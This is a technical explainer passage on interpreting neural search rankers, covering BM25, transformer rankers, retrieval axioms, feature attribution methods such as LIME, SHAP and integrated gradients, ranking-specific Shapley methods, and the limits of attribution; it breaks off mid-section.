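# Explaining Neural Ranking Models: Feature Attribution and Mechanistic Interpretability

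## What a neural ranking model computes, and two ways to explain it

A neural ranking model, or ranker, is a neural network that scores documents for a search query so that a search system can order them. Web search engines use rankers, and so do chatbots that look up documents before answering. With enough training data, a ranker usually orders documents better than earlier hand-written formulas. But it outputs only a score for each document, which doesn't show why one document scored higher than another. Researchers try to explain the scores in two main ways. Feature attribution gives each part of the input, typically each word, a number for its influence on the score. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover the steps inside the network that turn the words into the score.

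Suppose someone searches for "Quebec" and a system must rank two documents. Document A reads "Quebec is in Canada. Quebec is fun." Document B reads "Quebec is in Canada. It is fun." The sentences come from test material written for a neural ranker in *Pathway to Relevance* (Lu, Chen and Eickhoff, 2025). Both documents have seven words, but A repeats the query word where B has a pronoun. With a classical formula, we can work out why A should rank higher, and by how much, in a few lines of arithmetic.

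### BM25

BM25 dates from the 1990s and is still in wide use. It gives every query term its own contribution and adds the contributions up:

score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × TF(t, d) × (k₁ + 1) / (TF(t, d) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| / avgdl))

The sum runs over the terms t of the query q. The term frequency TF(t, d) is the number of times t occurs in document d, and the inverse document frequency IDF(t) measures how rare t is in the collection. The length of the document is |d|, and avgdl is the average document length. The operator of the search system sets the constants k₁ and b.

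If k₁ = 1.2 and the document is of average length, then |d| / avgdl is 1, b has no effect, and the IDF is multiplied by 2.2 × TF / (TF + 1.2). This factor is 1.0 for one occurrence of the term, 1.375 for two and 1.571 for three. It stays below 2.2 however often the term occurs, a flattening known as term saturation. If A and B are both of average length, A outscores B by 0.375 times the IDF of "Quebec", which fully explains why A ranks higher.

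A common version of IDF is ln((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the term. In a collection of a million documents, a word found in 1,000 of them has an IDF of about 6.9 and a word found in 100,000 has an IDF of about 2.2, so a match on the rarer word counts roughly three times as much. The constant b controls the penalty for length. At the usual setting of 0.75, a single occurrence counts as 0.71 in a document twice the average length and 1.26 in one half the average length.

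BM25 counts only exact matches, so a page that always uses "automobile" instead of "car" scores zero for the query "car". Neural rankers can connect the two words, but their scores no longer come from the arithmetic above.

### How neural rankers produce a score

A bi-encoder turns the query into one vector (a list of numbers) and the document into another. The score measures how similar the two vectors are, usually by their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The document's vector does not depend on the query, so a search engine can compute it in advance and store it. However, the bi-encoder compares only the two vectors, so it never compares individual words in the query with individual words in the document.

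A cross-encoder reads the query and document as one sequence and outputs one relevance score. Any word of the query can affect how the network processes any word of the document. In *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) call cross-encoders the most effective models in the field but also the least efficient, because the whole network has to run again for every query-document pair. ColBERT, one of the intermediate designs, keeps a separate vector for every token and compares the vectors at the end. Vast and colleagues consider it one of the easier designs to explain.

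A cross-encoder is too slow to run over ten million documents for each search, so a faster method first selects candidates. In the sample code of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), BM25 fetches 100 candidates and a small cross-encoder, ms-marco-MiniLM-L-12-v2, reorders them and keeps the best ten. A ranker used in this second step is called a reranker. (Lu and colleagues analyzed the internals of this same cross-encoder.) A faster model can also gain some of a cross-encoder's accuracy. *Bridging Language Gaps* (2025), a survey of search across languages, describes systems in which a bi-encoder learns to reproduce a cross-encoder's scores.

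Large language models can also rerank. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods into pointwise, pairwise and listwise.

- **Pointwise:** the prompt asks about each document on its own, whether it is relevant. If the model answers yes, the score is 1 plus the probability of "yes"; if it answers no, the score is 1 minus the probability of "no". A yes at 0.9 gives 1.9, and a no at 0.9 gives 0.1.
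- **Pairwise:** the prompt shows two documents and asks which is better. A document's score is its number of wins, with half a point for a tie. A hundred candidates make 4,950 pairs, so practical versions use a sorting procedure that skips most of them.
- **Listwise:** the prompt contains the query and a whole batch of numbered passages. The one printed in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Cross-Lingual Retrieval* (2025) tells the model to return only the passage numbers, best first, and not to explain.

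*ResRank* (2026) describes listwise reranking as the most effective of these, although Abdallah and colleagues note that its results depend heavily on the order of the passages in the prompt. It is also awkward to explain because no document has its own score, so anyone explaining the ranking must first choose a number to explain. FIRST, one of the methods Abdallah and colleagues list, provides such numbers because it takes the whole ranking from the model's scores for the first token of its answer.

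Many rankers are trained on MS MARCO, a large Microsoft collection of web search queries with labelled passages and documents. The TREC Deep Learning tracks test rankers on web search queries, 43 in the 2019 test set and 54 in the 2020 set, with relevance grades from 0 to 3. The usual measure, nDCG@10, adds up the grades of the first ten results, giving less weight to results lower in the list, and divides by the total for a perfect ordering, so the best possible score is 1. When Abdallah and colleagues compared rerankers on the 2019 queries, they reported 0.705 for monoBERT, a 2019 cross-encoder with 340 million parameters, and 0.743 for RankLLaMA, which has about twenty times as many. With only 43 queries, differences of a hundredth or two mean little. Still, the small BERT models used in most explanation research are not far behind much larger ones, at least on this test.

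### The parts of a transformer

The neural rankers above are all transformers, the architecture used in today's language models, and explanations of them repeatedly refer to the same few parts.

The text is first split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, the software name "Tosca" becomes "to" and "sca". A cross-encoder built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, also adds special tokens that don't stand for words in the text. The sequence starts with CLS (for "classification"), followed by the query, a SEP ("separator"), the document and, usually, another SEP. The network is trained to tell relevant documents from irrelevant ones, and a small classifier computes the score from only the vector in the CLS position after the last layer. Information about Quebec can therefore affect the score only if it has reached that position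 by then.

Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token, and every layer adds to it twice. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of mechanistic interpretability, write a layer as two additions:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

Here h is the residual stream as it enters the layer. After all the layers, the last vector is the starting embedding plus everything the components added. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) use this to write a model's output as a sum with one term for each component, so that we can examine how much each one contributed directly. The equations leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. In recent models, that step comes before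 each component and has little effect on this decomposition. BERT, an older model, rescales the stream itself after every addition, so the sum is more of an approximation for BERT-based rankers.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head uses the residual stream to compute a query vector (unrelated to the search query), a key vector and a value vector. To update one position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query vector with the key vector of every position. It scales the results, and the softmax function turns them into weights that add up to 1, so scaled results of 3, 0 and 0 become weights of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. The head then averages the value vectors using those weights, and a final matrix converts the average into an update to the residual stream. If a head's weights from "Quebec" in the document fall mostly on "Quebec" in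 the query, information about the match can pass between them.

Researchers name heads by layer and number, both counted from zero, so 10.1 is head 1 in layer 10. In BERT, a head can draw on positions before and after its own, but in GPT-type language models it can draw only on its own position and earlier ones, so the first token of a prompt can't collect information from the rest the way CLS does in BERT.

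The feed-forward layers process each position separately. One matrix expands the position's vector, a nonlinear function transforms each entry of the expanded vector, and a second matrix returns it to its original size. The entries of the expanded vector are the neurons.

### Retrieval axioms

To recognise which steps in such a network are part of judging relevance, many researchers start from conditions that information retrieval had written down long before. *A Formal Study of Information Retrieval Heuristics* (Fang, Tao and Zhai, 2004) defined six conditions that any reasonable scoring function should meet, and the field now calls such conditions retrieval axioms. Four of the axioms below come from that paper, and STMC1 comes from *Semantic Term Matching in Axiomatic Approaches to Information Retrieval* (Fang and Zhai, 2006).

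| Axiom | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TFC1 | Of two equally long documents, the one with more occurrences of the query term scores higher. | For "Quebec", document A beats document B. |
| STMC1 | If neither of two one-word documents matches the query term, the one closer to it in meaning scores higher. | For "car", "vehicle" beats "fish". |
| TFC2 | At equal length, each further occurrence of the query term adds less than the one before. | Going from 1 to 2 occurrences adds more than going from 100 to 101. |
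| LNC1 | An extra word from outside the query must not raise the score. | "Quebec is in Canada" does at least as well alone as with a remark about Robert Frost after it. |
| TDC | At equal length and with equally many query-term occurrences in total, more occurrences of the rarer term must not score lower. | For "Tosca tool", one "Tosca" is worth at least as much as one "tool". |

BM25 predates the axioms and mostly satisfies them. With the settings used earlier, the second occurrence of a term adds 0.375 to the multiplier and the 101st adds less than 0.0003, as TFC2 requires. But Fang and colleagues point out that the IDF formula turns negative for a term found in more than half of all documents, so each extra match lowers the score. None of the three classical formulas they examined met all six conditions in every case. They also stress that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient,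 so a scoring function could meet all of them and still rank badly.

Axioms are useful for studying neural rankers because they show how to build a pair of documents that differ in only one respect, so any change in score must come from that difference. In practice, the pairs are a little looser than the axioms require. To test TFC1, Lu and colleagues append the query term to a document, which also makes the document one word longer. Strictly speaking, that change falls under another of the 2004 axioms, TF-LNC, which covers added query terms. To test STMC1, they append a term similar to the query term, and in their own example they use "Toronto" for "Quebec". The two words are close in the statistical sense that embeddings capture, but a reader searching for Quebec would probably not want results about Toronto.

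In *Towards Axiomatic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*, Völske, Bondarenko and colleagues (2021) tried to explain the rankings of five neural rankers with 20 axioms. For each pair of documents, they recorded whether each axiom favored one document, the other or neither. Few real documents have exactly equal lengths, so for TFC1, which compares documents of equal length, they allowed a difference of up to 10%. They then trained a simple classifier to reproduce the ranker's order from these preferences alone. The classifier did well when the ranker's scores for the two documents were far apart and much worse when they were close. Overall, the neural rankings were about as hard to reconstruct as those of classical formulas. The axioms therefore capture something that rankers respond to, but a ranker's agreement with an axiom doesn't show what the network computes to produce that agreement.

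### Which inputs mattered, and which steps produced the output

Feature attribution identifies which parts of the input affected the score. The simplest method is to delete a word and run the ranker again. If document A's score drops from 5.0 to 4.2 without its first "Quebec", that word gets an attribution of 0.8. More careful methods include Shapley values, which average a word's effect over many combinations of deletions, and integrated gradients, which add up the score's sensitivity to the word along a path from a blank input to the real one.

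An attribution method might give nearly all the credit for document A's score to its two occurrences of "Quebec". That may be enough for someone who only wants to check that the ranker is not reacting to a stray brand name, but very different computations could produce the same attributions. The network might count exact copies of the query word, it might compare meanings (in which case "Toronto" would have received some credit too), or it might have learned that pages opening with a place name tend to be encyclopedia entries. These rankers would agree on document A's score but give other documents different scores.

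Mechanistic interpretability aims to explain which internal steps produced the output. Barez and colleagues call an analysis mechanistic if it examines the model's internals (its intermediate vectors, components or learned parameters) and makes causal claims based on interventions that change something inside the model. Deleting a word from the input is an intervention, but it doesn't examine the internals. Training a probe, a small classifier that reads some property from the network's activations, does examine them, but it establishes only a correlation until someone alters what the probe found and observes the output. Activation patching meets both criteria. The researcher copies an internal vector from the run on document A into the run on document B and checks whether B's score rises. Researchers often look for a circuit, a set of components and connections that together carry out one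 computation.

The two approaches have no sharp boundary. Methods that score words can also score attention heads and neurons, and Barez and colleagues argue that attribution then begins to overlap with mechanistic work. The choice between the approaches often depends on how well they scale. Vast and colleagues compared three cross-encoders across many datasets and did not use patching because it is hard to scale. Barez and colleagues add that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete, and that finding a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour. *Tutorial on Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chen, Heuss and Eickhoff, 2026), presented at a conference, described the mechanistic approach as still "largely unexplored" in information retrieval. Two of its three presenters also co-wrote *Pathway to Relevance*.

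Researchers disagree about what "mechanistic" means. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) found four uses of the word: research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network, any research that looks at a network's internals, work from one particular community with roots in AI safety, and all interpretability research. They trace the term to Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, who introduced it in 2020 to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, the dominant attribution method in image recognition at the time. The two criteria of Barez and colleagues, who include Saphra, match the causal meaning. Some researchers want a stricter definition, under which an explanation counts only if it traces the complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that most early work labelled mechanistic would not meet this definition.

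## Scoring the inputs: feature attribution for ranked lists

The simplest kind of feature attribution, deleting one word at a time, can underestimate the contribution of words that can stand in for each other. Suppose document A scores 5.0 in full, 4.2 after deleting either of its two occurrences of "Quebec", and 2.0 after deleting both. Each single deletion lowers the score by 0.8, so the two words seem to contribute 1.6 together, but deleting both lowers it by 3.0. The usual remedy is to run the ranker on many partial versions of the text and combine the results.

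### LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients

LIME, which dates from 2016, approximates the ranker with a simple formula that only has to hold near the text in question. It makes many copies of the text with randomly chosen words missing, runs the ranker on each copy, and fits a linear formula to the scores:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φ_d z_d

Here zᵢ is 1 if word i is present in the copy and 0 if it is missing. The fitted coefficient φᵢ is the word's attribution. Copies closer to the original get more weight in the fit. If the full text has weight 1, each copy missing one "Quebec" has weight 0.5, and the copy missing both has weight 0.25, then each "Quebec" gets an attribution of 1.27. The two add up to about 2.5, closer to 3.0 but still short of it because no straight line passes through all the scores.

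Shapley values go back to a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on dividing a group's joint earnings among its members. In our case, the members are words. A value function v(S) gives the ranker's score when only the words in the set S are present. With N as the set of all d words, the attribution of word i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out word i. The second bracket is how much the score rises when word i joins S. The first is the probability that exactly the words in S come before i if we put the words back in random order. So a Shapley value is a word's average effect on arrival, over all possible orders. The first "Quebec" to arrive raises the score from 2.0 to 4.2, and the second raises it from 4.2 to 5.0. Each occurrence arrives first half the time, so each gets (2.2 + 0.8) / 2 = 1.5, and the two add up to 3.0.

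Shapley proved that this is the only way of sharing credit that meets four conditions:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the total.
- **Symmetry:** interchangeable members get equal shares.
- **Dummy:** a member who never changes anything gets zero.
- **Additivity:** the shares for a sum of two games are the sums of the shares.

Exact Shapley values are slow to compute because the formula needs a score for every subset of words, and twenty words have about a million subsets. In practice, people score only a sample of the subsets. KernelSHAP, the most common version, fits the same linear formula as LIME but weights the subsets so that the fit would give the exact Shapley values if it used all of them.

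Integrated gradients start from the gradient, which measures how much the output changes for a tiny change in each input. A gradient at a single point can mislead. In BM25, the factor 2.2 × TF / (TF + 1.2) is already flattening out at two occurrences, where its slope is 0.26. Two occurrences times that slope gives 0.52, although they actually contribute 1.375. Integrated gradients avoid the problem by averaging the slope along a straight path from a baseline input x′, which stands for the absence of content, to the real input x:

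IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

As the number of occurrences goes from zero to two, the BM25 factor has an average slope of 0.6875, and multiplying it by two gives 1.375. Software usually approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps. A word can't be partly present, so for text the path runs through the tokens' embeddings, and each token's attribution is the sum of the attributions for its embedding's entries.

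The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the real output and the baseline output. This property is called completeness. To prove it, let h(α) be the model's output a fraction α of the way along the path. By the chain rule, the slope of h is the sum, over all inputs, of each partial derivative times (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives h(1) − h(0) = f(x) − f(x′) on the left and the sum of the attributions on the right. Shapley's efficiency condition is the same property for subsets of words. Completeness fixes only the total, and how the total is split among the inputs depends on the baseline.

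*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, shows that all three fit the linear form above but compute the coefficients differently. LIME and KernelSHAP only require running the ranker on altered inputs, while integrated gradients require access to the network itself.

### One score, one pair or the whole list

Each of these methods explains a single number. A search engine shows people an order, so whoever wants an explanation has to decide which number to explain, and the decision can reverse the answer. Take a ranker with two features, a and b, whose effects simply add up:

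| Features shown | D1 | D2 | D3 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a only | 3 | 1 | 0 | D1, D2, D3 |
| b only | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | D2, D1, D3 |
| a and b | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | D1, D2, D3 |

To explain the whole list, we need a value function that compares orders. One choice is Kendall's tau, which takes the number of document pairs that two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Feature a alone reproduces the full order, so its tau is 1. Feature b alone puts two pairs in the right order and one in the wrong order, so its tau is 1/3. If we set the value to 0 when the ranker has neither feature, then a adds 1 when it is added first and 2/3 when it is added second, an average of 5/6. Feature b adds 1/3 when it is added first and 0 when it is added second, an average of 1/6.

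By this measure, *a* matters five times as much as *b*. But D2's own score is 3, of which *b* supplies 2 and *a* supplies 1, so for that document *b* matters twice as much as *a*. We could also ask why D1 beats D2 by one point. Here *a* contributes +2 and *b* contributes −1, so *b* works against the result. All three answers are correct. Someone auditing the order of the results needs the first, and the owner of page D2 who wants to know where its score comes from needs the second.

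Early adaptations of LIME to search mostly recast ranking as a problem LIME could already handle. EXS, from 2019, treats the ranker as a classifier that decides, for instance, whether a document belongs in the top ten. Two later methods apply Shapley values to the whole ranked list.

### RankingSHAP

The features in *RankingSHAP* (2025) are numbers that describe each document in relation to the query, such as its BM25 score, rather than words. To hide a feature, the method replaces its value in every document at once with values from a background sample. The ranker then orders the altered documents, and Kendall's tau measures how closely the new order matches the original. Tau serves as the value function, from which unmodified KernelSHAP estimates each feature's Shapley value. *RankingSHAP* argues that all four Shapley conditions still hold because the ranker and the tau calculation together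 form an ordinary function with a single output. Other value functions can replace tau, such as one based only on the top few documents or on the position of a single document.

The first test uses an invented hiring system with known biases. It scores candidates by adding up skills, experience and grades, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Anyone who doesn't meet the job requirements has their score multiplied by 0.1, except graduates of one favoured university. Graduates of another university have their scores multiplied by 0.7. By our calculation from the paper's candidate data, one unqualified graduate of the favoured university scores 2.27 and comes first, just ahead of a qualified candidate with 2.18. A qualified candidate from the disfavoured university, with the same skills, experience and grades as that graduate, drops from 2.27 to 1.59 and finishes behind two weaker applicants.

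All the methods detected the favouritism, but only *RankingSHAP* gave the university more weight than usual when the disfavoured candidate was in the list. When everyone in a list meets the requirements, the requirements can't affect the order, and *RankingSHAP* gave them a value near zero. Ordinary SHAP, which explains one candidate at a time, still gave them high values because each candidate's score would drop sharply without them.

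The second test uses two standard datasets, MQ2008 (46 features per document) and MSLR-10k (136). The table shows how many places off, on average, each method ranked the three most important features.

| Method | MQ2008 | MSLR-10k |
|---|---|---|
| RankingSHAP | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| RankLIME, a version of LIME for whole lists | 1.2 | 13.2 |
| SHAP, averaged over the top five documents | 2.7 | 24.1 |
| LIME, averaged over the top five documents | 10.9 | 13.4 |
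| Random | 21.1 | 66.9 |

These gaps are large, but the "true" importances in this test are themselves Shapley values of the Kendall's tau function, estimated with far more samples (65,536 per explanation). The test therefore shows that *RankingSHAP* approximates its own target well with relatively few samples, but not that this target is the right measure of importance. Ordinary SHAP does worse partly because it estimates a different quantity. Accuracy also drops further down the list of features. Over all 136 features of MSLR-10k, *RankingSHAP* was off by 26.4 places on average, against 45.3 for random guessing. The ranker was an ensemble of decision trees, so the test doesn't measure how well the method works on a transformer reading text.

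### RankSHAP

*RankSHAP* (Chowdhury, Zick and Allan, 2025) starts from the claim that existing attribution methods for rankings often contradict each other. It treats tokens as features, masks them in the query and the documents, and uses nDCG as its value function, which gives most weight to the top results.

Switching from Kendall's tau to nDCG can change Shapley values substantially. In the earlier example with features a and b, suppose the three documents have relevance grades of 2, 1 and 0. The usual formula for nDCG divides each grade by the base-2 logarithm of one plus the document's position. The full order and the order from a alone both have an nDCG of 1. The order from b alone swaps the top two documents and still gets 0.86. With an empty input again worth 0, the Shapley values are 0.57 for a and 0.43 for b, instead of 0.83 and 0.17. Feature b now looks nearly as important as a,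 although the ranker and the masks are the same.

An earlier version of the paper, *RankSHAP* (2024), sets out four axioms for rankings, all defined in terms of nDCG:

- **Rank-Efficiency:** the attributions add up to the nDCG they are meant to explain.
- **Rank-Missingness:** a feature that contributes nothing gets zero.
- **Rank-Symmetry:** features that contribute equally get equal scores.
- **Rank-Monotonicity:** a feature whose contributions grow must not lose credit.

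That version also states that *RankingSHAP* violates the axioms, while *RankingSHAP* claims to inherit Shapley's original four. The two claims are probably compatible, because Shapley's theorem applies to any value function, so each method satisfies the axioms for the value function it uses. Attributions that add up to a Kendall's tau will generally not add up to an nDCG, so *RankingSHAP* can fail an axiom stated in terms of nDCG even though its mathematics is correct. The choice of method then depends on whether a swap at position 40 should count as much as a swap at the top. For web search, where few people scroll that far, nDCG seems the more natural choice.

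Chowdhury and colleagues evaluated the method by its fidelity, meaning how well the attributions account for the ranker's behaviour. They included a ranker built on the language model LLaMA2, which makes their evidence more relevant to neural rankers than the test of *RankingSHAP*, which used a tree-based ranker. They also ran a user study, but the percentages quoted for it in the 2024 version don't match the paper's table of results, so it is hard to say how large the advantage for human readers was.

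### Finding out what a dense retriever relies on

Dense retrievers are bi-encoders that search a whole collection by comparing vectors. Integrated gradients suit them well because anyone who runs one usually has access to the network. In *Interpretability Analysis of Domain Adapted Dense Retrievers*, Yüksel and Kamps (2025) used integrated gradients to see what changes when a retriever trained on MS MARCO adapts to a new field. The adaptation method generates artificial queries for documents in that field and has a cross-encoder score the matches. It raised nDCG@10 from 0.651 to 0.716 on TREC-COVID (biomedical papers) and from 0.267 to 0.368 on FiQA (financial questions).

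Yüksel and Kamps ran the attribution twice for each query-document pair, once with the query replaced by padding tokens, which carry no content, and once with the document replaced instead. To explain a ranking, they added up each token's attributions over the top 25 documents. For a query about complications of Covid, "corona" and "disease" were important although neither is in the query, which suggests that the model matches by meaning. "Complications" helped the match with one relevant document but had a negative attribution for the ranking as a whole, so here too a word's attribution depends on whether we explain a document or a list.

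The most useful finding is that the original model gave the titles of Covid papers clearly negative total attributions, while the adapted model gave them positive ones. Yüksel and Kamps point to the adaptation data, which put the title at the start of each document, so the model may have learned to attend to the opening words. Attribution can't separate a preference for titles from a preference for whatever comes first, but someone debugging a search system can easily test this by moving the title to the end and checking whether it still gets a positive attribution. Most of the other findings rest on a few queries and word clouds, and Yüksel and Kamps present them as a first look.

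For a bi-encoder, it can also help to know which query word matched which document word. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a survey, describes an extension of integrated gradients that assigns a value to each pair of tokens, one from each text. For the query "car", these values could show how much of the similarity score comes from "automobile". In the exact version, the values add up to the similarity score, but the model needs some additional training first. An approximate version works on any existing model, and its results correlate with the exact ones.

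Single words may be too small a unit for explaining dense retrievers, because these models build their vectors from whole sentences and passages. *Listwise Explanation of Embedding-Based Rankings via Semantic Chunk Grouping* (Kim, Yoo and Kwak, 2026) therefore groups pieces of text with related meanings across all the documents in a list. Masking a group removes the related evidence from every document at once, and a Shapley calculation measures each group's contribution to the ranking. Grouping also leaves fewer features to mask than treating each word as a feature.

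### Putting the scores to work

If attributions identify which query words are helping, they should be useful for improving queries. Garouani and Mothe (2026), in *Improving Neural Retrieval with Attribution-Guided Query Rewriting*, tested this on two retrievers, SPLADE and TCT-ColBERT. They computed integrated gradients for each query word, averaged them over the top five documents, then gave the scores to a language model and told it to keep the strong words and clarify the weak ones. For "What is actually in chicken nuggets?", "nuggets" scored 0.648, "chicken" scored 0.217 and every other word scored less than 0.02, and the rewritten query asked about ingredients.

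Across three collections and two retrievers, nDCG@10 improved in five of six cases. The largest gain was on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, where TCT-ColBERT went from 0.577 to 0.636. Rewriting the query without the scores reached 0.598 there, and in the other five cases it did worse than leaving the query unchanged. So the scores seem to provide useful information, although a comparison with shuffled scores would have made the evidence stronger.

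Garouani and Mothe also tried keeping only the words with above-average scores, which reduces the example query to "chicken nuggets". Results got much worse everywhere, and nDCG@10 for TCT-ColBERT on SciFact fell from 0.577 to 0.066. A low attribution therefore doesn't mean that a word is dispensable. The words "what is in" each contribute little, but without them it is unclear that the person wants to know the ingredients.

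### Models that can only be tested from outside

Many language-model rerankers run on another company's servers, so researchers can't access the gradients that integrated gradients requires. Masking still works, even for a listwise reranker that returns only passage numbers, because Kendall's tau can compare the rankings before and after masking using only their order. *ir_explain* (Saha, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is a Python library that collects explanation methods for retrieval, so researchers rarely have to write the masking code from scratch. The main obstacle is cost, since every masked version of the input requires another paid call to the model.

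Asking the model what influenced it would take less computation, but the answers are unreliable. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B yes-or-no questions with several documents each and asked which document's removal would change its decision most. The paper reports that the model named the right one on only 26% of 200 questions. The right answer was determined by removing each document in turn and measuring the change in the probability of "yes".

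Comparing whole rankings is another test that takes little compute, but it is coarse. *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* (2026) reports a Kendall's tau of between 0.19 and 0.41 between BM25's order and the orders produced by three language-model rerankers. If there are no ties, the rerankers agreed with BM25 on roughly 60 to 70% of document pairs, where chance would give 50%. They are clearly doing something other than BM25, but this comparison doesn't reveal which words they respond to, whereas masking can.

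Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so a word with no influence may get a nonzero Shapley value just because the runs with and without it happened to differ. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) found in *llmSHAP* that the way the calculation is implemented determines which of Shapley's guarantees still hold under this randomness. Where the provider allows it, using the probability of "yes" instead of a sampled answer avoids much of the problem.

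Whole passages can serve as features too. *Re-Ranking Through an Attribution Lens for Citation Quality in Legal QA* (2026) uses 1,116 questions about judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. For each question, a language model writes an answer from ten retrieved passages. A variant of LIME replaces one or two pieces of the input at a time and measures how much less probable the answer becomes. A passage on the right topic but the wrong legal principle gets a low score, because the answer doesn't depend on it. Running this for every new question would be slow, so a cross-encoder learns to predict the scores and reranks the passages before the language model writes its answer.

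## What can be proved about the limits of attribution scores

Two rankers can have the same score and attributions for a document, yet their scores can change by different amounts when someone deletes a word. Suppose a query has two terms, and let x₁ and x₂ be 1 or 0 depending on whether the document contains each term. Ranker f scores a document 1 if it contains both terms and 0 otherwise, so f = x₁ × x₂. Ranker g adds half a point for each term, so g = (x₁ + x₂) / 2. Both rankers score a document with both terms 1 and an empty document 0.

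Suppose two rankers score a document by whether it contains each of two query terms, with f = x₁x₂ and g = (x₁ + x₂)/2, where xᵢ is 1 if term i is present and 0 if it is absent. With the empty document as the baseline, Shapley values and integrated gradients both assign 1/2 to each term, for both rankers. For Shapley values, the first term added to the document raises f by 0 and the second raises it by 1, so each term averages 1/2 over the two orders. Each term raises g by 1/2 in either order. For integrated gradients, the slope of f with respect to x₁ is x₂, which rises from 0 to 1 along the path and averages 1/2, while the slope of g is 1/2 everywhere. But deleting one term from the document lowers f to 0 and g only to 1/2.

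A third ranker, h = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, gives full credit for either term alone. It gets the same attributions too.

| Ranker | Score with both terms | Score with one term | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| f (needs both terms) | 1 | 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| g (half credit for each) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| h (needs either term) | 1 | 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

Removing the word "hotels" from a page about Quebec hotels could reduce the page's score to zero, halve it or leave it unchanged, and the attributions don't indicate which.

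Averaging removes the difference between the rankers. With two terms there are four possible documents, and the Shapley calculation reduces their four scores to two numbers. With 20 words, it reduces about a million scores to 20 attributions, so many different rankers must have the same attributions. Deleting one word at a time distinguishes these three rankers, since the drops are 1, 1/2 and 0. But it can't distinguish h from a ranker that ignores both words, because both words get zero in each case.

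### Same function, same scores

The rankers f, g and h behave differently, so further tests on documents can distinguish them. Other networks differ only in their internal computation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs. They argue that an attribution method should always give such networks identical attributions, a requirement they call implementation invariance.

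Two networks can compute the same function f in different ways. One might multiply x₁ and x₂, while the other squares their sum, subtracts the square of their difference and divides by four. Since (x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)² = 4x₁x₂, their outputs agree for every input. Their gradients therefore agree too, so integrated gradients gives both networks the same scores for a given input and baseline. Shapley values depend only on outputs, so they are also the same for both networks.

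A mechanistic explanation would have to differ between these two networks, because one multiplies and the other squares and subtracts. If a method must give both networks the same scores, its scores can't reveal that difference, even with better sampling or a better baseline. No experiment that only changes the input and observes the output could distinguish the networks, so a researcher has to examine their internals.

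For other purposes, it is useful that attributions depend only on the function a network computes. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that training from different starting points can produce different internal parameters for the same function, and that this should not change the attributions. A site owner who asks which words helped a page doesn't care how the network does its calculations. An auditor may want to compare two companies' rankers without knowing how either network was built. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives the same reason for the axiom, noting that without it, attributions may carry information about the network's architecture, which a mechanistic researcher wants but the auditor doesn't.

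Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a popular method without this property. It divides the output into shares and passes them backwards through the network, layer by layer. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies LRP to the product of 2, 3 and 4, using a rule that splits the credit for each multiplication equally. If the network first multiplies 2 by 3 and then multiplies the result by 4, the inputs get 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. In both cases, setting any input to zero removes the whole output of 24. The paper reports the same kind of discrepancy in small trained attention networks. LRP scores therefore depend on the order of computation, but they don't describe it, because nobody could work out the steps from the scores in a network with millions of operations.

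For text, the invariance of integrated gradients is limited because the path from the baseline runs through points that correspond to no real text. The ranker x₁ × x₂² agrees with f on every real document, since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0. But integrated gradients give 1/2 and 1/2 for f, and 1/3 and 2/3 for the other ranker, because the two differ between 0 and 1. Shapley values, which use only real combinations of words, give 1/2 and 1/2 for both.

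The two methods can also disagree about the same ranker. Suppose a ranker scores a document by the count of its least frequent query term, min(x₁, x₂), and in one document the first term occurs once and the second three times. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the rarer term, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use this example, say that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". They also say that their method does not address interactions between features or the logic of the network.

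### The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that pairs like rankers f and g exist for almost any question about how a model responds to a numeric feature.

The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus a baseline output, which may be an average. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

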